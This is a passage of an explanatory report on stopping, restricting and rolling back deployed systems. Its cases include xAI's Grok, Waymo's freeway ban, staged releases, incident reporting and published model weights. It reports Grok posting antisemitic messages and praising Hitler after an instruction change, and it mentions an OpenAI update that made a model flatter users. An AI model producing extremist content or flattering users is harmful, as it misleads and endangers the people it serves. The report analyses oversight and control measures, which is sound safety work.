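Changing a model's instructions can also cause the problem. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that supplies instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said the change had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremist users.

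Tests of the model alone could not have caught this, because the model had not changed. Editing a few sentences of a chatbot's instructions can change its behaviour for everyone who uses it, so such edits deserve regression tests, particularly on hostile messages. Developers may be tempted to treat these edits as too minor to test because they are quick to reverse.

### Waymo's freeway ban

OpenAI and xAI decided themselves when to withdraw their changes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, also answers to regulators who can restrict its cars. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, wrote new software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)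 it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

Waymo again recorded incidents in closed lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" that had persisted despite Waymo's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

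On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the car industry, a recall can be a software update that the company installs remotely. One recall dealt with the closed lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

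The DMV had gained the power to restrict Waymo in this way only in April. Under the old rules it could suspend or revoke a permit but not limit it, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains. When another company, Cruise, had a series of incidents in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or require a human in the car.

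A regulator with only drastic powers may hesitate to use them, so adding more limited powers can lead it to act sooner. Using the limited powers also preserves more of a system's benefits. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, taking them off city streets as well could have put passengers at greater risk.

Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. The 11 incidents in 40 days, about one every 3.6 days, give a rough idea of how much data that would take. If new software made no difference, there would be only a 5% chance of going 11 days without an incident. But identical cars can make the same mistake at the same closure, and if the 11 incidents came from only five closures, the same confidence would require 24 days without an incident. That would show only that the software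 had helped. Showing that it had made incidents ten times rarer would take about ten times as long. Until the restriction ends, Waymo would have to gather this evidence in other states, in simulation or on closed tracks.

An earlier Waymo repair shows why monitoring has to continue after a fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo updated the software, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair failed.

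### Ways to limit the damage

| Method | What it reduces | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release to a few users first | The number of people exposed | OpenAI's trial did not measure flattery |
| Rollback to the previous version | How long people are exposed | OpenAI needed two days to recognise the problem |
| Duty to report incidents | The time before outsiders know | California's DMV learned of stalled robotaxis from social media and the news |
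| Power to restrict or stop use | Dependence on the company's own judgement | The FAA waited for more data on the 737 MAX |

Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm it can do, but makes that harm harder to detect. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in a million each day, and the product has 100 million daily users. Over five days, a full release would harm 500 people, while a release to 1% of users would harm five, and five scattered cases are easy to miss. A staged release works best when the developer looks for particular harms and makes it easy for users to complain.

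Incident reports help regulators only if the law covers the right incidents. California now requires companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must include how long the car blocked the road. The state's AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mainly by catastrophic risk, death or injury, so the GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified. An aviation regulator, by contrast, tries to collect reports of minor events because they can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

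The European Commission can now also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine one that refuses. To use this power in time, the Commission would need to learn about a problem within days, as OpenAI did from its own monitoring.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

All these ways of stopping a system depend on someone controlling it or knowing where it is. Waymo owns every car in its fleet and can update them all. Boeing did not own the 737 MAXs in service, but there were only 387, and regulators could identify the 59 airlines that operated them.

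A developer cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can copy the files. It can remove them from its website, release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to delete the old one, but it cannot find the copies on private computers, which work without any connection to the developer. A court order or a directive has the same limitation, because nobody keeps a register of who has the files. Businesses that care about their reputation will probably install a correction, but someone who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the original.

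Publishing a model also protects users against bad updates. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the version it tested, and no supplier can replace it without warning. But if a model could do serious harm, the developer has to determine whether it is safe before publishing it, and should test what it can do once other people remove its safeguards.

### When going back does harm

Restoring an old version also restores its faults. If Waymo had returned its fleet to October's software because of the closed lanes, it would have lost the 6 November update that improved how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic. Removing MCAS from the 737 MAX without a replacement would have left the aircraft in breach of the handling rules. A targeted restriction, like the freeway ban, can avoid this problem if the new fault appears only in some conditions.

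People also adapt to the newer version. In the hospital example, doctors stopped reading the notes after the new model arrived, so 10 missed allergies in 10,000 summaries got through. The old model misses twice as many, so although the hospital had properly approved it, restoring it would let 20 in 10,000 through unless doctors resumed their checks. Before switching back, the hospital should warn doctors and confirm that they are reading the notes again. If the new model is too dangerous to use in the meantime, it would be safer to turn the assistant off and have doctors work from the notes until the old version is ready. The hospital can do this only if it still has enough staff and time.
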